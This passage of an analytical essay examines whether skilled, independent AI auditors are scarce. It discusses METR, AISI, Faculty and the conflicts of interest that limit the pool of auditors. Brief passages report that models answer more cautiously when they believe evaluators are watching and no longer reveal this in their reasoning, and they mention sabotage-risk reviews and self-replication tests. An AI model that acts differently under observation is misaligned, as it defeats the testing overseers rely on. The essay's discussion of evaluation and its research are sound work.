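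Defenders of the scarcity claim can use the shortage as evidence. Since 2023, AISI has given away its testing software, specialists have published guides, and ARENA has taught the basics in a week. If good evaluators are still hard to find despite this, the skill may be hard to teach. But the shortage may instead exist because companies and legislators suddenly wanted many more evaluators and gave them a bigger job, in which case it is weak evidence about 2023.

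### How many are missing?

*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), an article for the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that too few people have the right skills for a strict auditing system, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions involved, or related ones about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable.

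Frazier teaches some of these skills, and Purser's employer exists to develop auditing, so both have reasons to want more investment in it. They may well be right, but neither remark shows how large the shortage is or how long it would take to train more auditors.

The shortage is also partly a forecast. Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating Irwin's strict system in November. It would require an annual audit of each company and a separate evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. The White House accord is much easier to satisfy. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified to do an assessment or what counts as independence. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules. Still, with no minimum qualification, a company can probably find an auditor by 31 December. It is unclear whether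 there are enough good auditors, because nobody has set a standard for what makes one good.

The number needed depends heavily on that standard. Anthropic is giving six METR staff access much like its own employees have. A team of that size at each of the six companies would take 36 people, only 13 more than the number of technical researchers AISI had in February 2024. But Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes a much more demanding view from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. If each development team had 50 distinct roles, the six companies would need about 300 auditors.

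If even 36 people are hard to find, the shortage would be of people experienced enough to challenge a company's own researchers, since AI safety fellowships already produce plenty of beginners. That would fit the scarcity claim quite well. If 300 or more people are actually needed, there could be a shortage even of a skill that good engineers learn quickly.

### Skilled, but not independent

An auditor has to be independent as well as skilled. Independence mattered less in 2023, when the Taskforce could hire somebody from OpenAI or DeepMind and benefit from what they had learned there. An auditor with the same history may still own shares in the company or be judging the work of friends.

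Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They take this from an earlier paper and give no count of their own. If they are right, many of the people who could do an audit are ineligible because of their ties to the companies. Suppose 200 people have the skill to audit Anthropic, but 120 work there or own its shares and another 40 work for its competitors. That leaves 40 auditors. A government that simply wanted to hire testers, as Britain did in 2023, could have approached all 200.

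Drawing on a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Kalkar and colleagues also describe evaluators and company staff who know each other socially and think alike about the dangers of AI. They fear an ideological "monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same problems. They compare this with forensic science, which had to develop safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions were not enough.

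Kalkar and colleagues have their own stake in broadening AI evaluation. They want evaluators to study how AI affects schools, workplaces and public services, as well as whether it could cause a catastrophe. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of them organise a project that supplies methods for testing AI in everyday use. More money for that kind of evaluation could mean more work for them. One of the four, Rumman Chowdhury, was a Taskforce recruit from outside the safety community's tradition.

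The overlap has also become a political problem. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the top companies. Some evaluators, including people at METR, have also been attacked for their ties to effective altruism. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended, according to a METR spokesperson. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

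These objections concern people's connections and beliefs, as did those in the dispute over Christiano's own appointment in 2024. Curi reports no objection that METR tests models badly. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from the companies are well suited to judging what models can do. They thus concede the overlap and attribute it to where the skilled people are.

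The search for alternatives might eventually show whether the safety community holds most of the skill. Officials who distrust METR have good reason to try other firms, such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations fail to measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities, or how much its responses to prompts vary. A competent engineer could raise both points without having worked on AI risk. If companies still keep returning to METR, substitutes may be hard to find, but the companies may also prefer METR because they know it and do not have to fund it.

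### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic is bringing in both kinds of evaluator, so they can be roughly compared as they work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* lists a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, among the three most common public benchmarks in AI companies' own reports on biological risk. SecureBio will presumably work on biological risk at Anthropic too.

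Accenture, a large consulting firm, will work through its specialist AI business, Faculty, which the Taskforce hired in October 2023. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's work will include attacking models to find their weaknesses, testing their safeguards and conducting alignment assessments, which examine whether a model has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

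Together that is at least $400 million a year. A quarter of it would pay for 200 evaluators at $500,000 a year each. The share and the cost per person are guesses, but the estimate shows how much demand may have grown since the Taskforce was looking for a couple of dozen researchers.

METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before the new access began, and two more documents on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it also published a doubt about the company's assessment, saying it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

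The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge METR's reasoning, which limits what they can learn about its skill from the assessment.

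Faculty does not appear to have published any results from Anthropic yet. This is not evidence that it lacks skill, because Anthropic announced the partnership only in mid-September and said many details were still unsettled. METR also already knew the company, having spent the previous year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

Even when Faculty does publish, the comparison will be imperfect. The two organisations have different tasks, and Faculty has been close to this field since 2023, so its success would not show how quickly a complete outsider can learn. If Faculty missed a serious problem, people would suspect a lack of independence as much as a lack of skill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also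 the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Faculty's hiring may be more informative than its first report. A firm with this much money could hire from METR and AISI or train software engineers from banks, and its choice would indicate which approach it thought would work.

### How the job has grown

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Most of this would have been familiar to an evaluator from the Taskforce's first summer. A year later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) instead assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work or its users' work was very low but not negligible.

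| Date | Evaluator | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ARC Evals | Whether GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources and copy themselves |
| November 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | One model's abilities in three areas, and its safeguards |
| October 2025 | METR | A company's argument that the risk of sabotage was very low |
| November 2026 | METR | How much AI was speeding up research inside a company |

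The evaluators now working inside companies are supposed to do even more. Anthropic expects them to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Someone could be excellent at building agents without knowing how to do most of this.

Other professions know how to do some of the work of auditing AI. Desai thinks an AI audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks on them, and assurance professionals, who have experience checking a company's controls and the evidence for them. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Interviewing staff and deciding whether to believe them is ordinary work for an auditor, and it was not among the skills that supposedly made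 the recruits of 2023 irreplaceable.

Some of the technical work is also new. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that leading models adapt their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to. They tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when they thought that person was from an AI company. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, and that newer models' reasoning no longer does. He said the field does not really know how to solve this. Testers now have to ask whether a model is behaving well because it has recognised them, whereas in 2023 they worried mainly about failing to get the best out of GPT-4, which is still a concern.

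Judgement has become more important too. Much of the redacted evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what to make of it, even though Anthropic's staff had far more information than any outsider. If experienced people struggle with this work, newcomers probably will too, so a shortage of people who can do it would not be surprising. Interpreting such evidence resembles the part of the 2023 work that was hardest to write down, which was predicting how much better an agent could become. But it is very different from building a scaffold and reading failed runs, which made up much of a government tester's job.

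Companies still need people to test each new model before release. If people who can do only that testing are still scarce after three years of public guides and software, the scarcity claim is much stronger. If employers can find them easily and lack only people who can judge a company's argument about sabotage, the shortage is mostly a result of the job having expanded. Frazier and Purser did not distinguish between these two shortages in what they told Irwin.

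### What would tell the explanations apart?

The November reports of a shortage are weak evidence that the skill is hard to learn, because there would have been a shortage by then even if it were easy. Irwin's article came out 45 days after the accord. If a firm had started recruiting new evaluators on the day of the accord, taken eight weeks to hire them and trained them for another eight, they would have been ready on 19 January 2027, nearly three weeks after the companies' deadline.

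State legislators had been proposing compulsory audits since 2024, so aspiring auditors could have started training earlier. But California's 2024 bill failed, and New York dropped its audit requirement before the governor signed its law. Until Illinois enacted a requirement in July 2026, anyone training as an auditor risked preparing for a job that no law would create. This does not explain the whole shortage, since METR, AISI and the companies were hiring evaluators throughout those years.

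We also can't tell from a shortage alone how fast a skill has spread. Suppose there were 50 competent evaluators in 2023 and the number doubled every year, reaching 400 in 2026. If employers wanted 60 in 2023 and 800 in 2026, the shortage would have grown from 10 people to 400 even though the skill was spreading quickly. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know how many competent evaluators there were each year, and nobody seems to have counted them.

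The start of the Illinois audits in 2028 will be a better test of the scarcity claim. It falls about 17 months after the governor signed the law, more than twice the 34 weeks needed to hire and train a slow learner on the most pessimistic assumption used earlier. If firms offer good salaries throughout that time and still cannot find people to run ordinary capability tests, a sudden jump in demand would not easily explain the shortage. Job advertisements would help to show whether this happens if they separated capability testing from reviews of company practice, and if somebody recorded how long each kind of post stayed empty and who filled it.

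Testing the evaluators themselves would be more direct. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving them proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. Where possible, the tests would be hidden among routine cases so that evaluators couldn't make a special effort for them. Kalkar and colleagues note that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

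A password-locked model of the kind METR suggested would be a suitable test case for elicitation. The organisers know what the model can do, so they can measure how much of it each evaluator finds. They could give the same locked model to METR's staff and to engineers who had been learning the work for 8, 16 and 26 weeks. If the engineers matched METR after eight weeks, the scarcity claim would look much weaker for elicitation. If they still missed half of the model's abilities after 26 weeks, the claim would look much stronger.

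Even this experiment would be stronger evidence about 2023 if the newcomers failed than if they succeeded. They could learn from Inspect, METR's guidelines and three years of other people's mistakes, so an engineer who failed with that help would probably have failed without it, unless the work has become harder. An engineer who succeeded might have done so only because of material that did not exist when the Taskforce was hiring.
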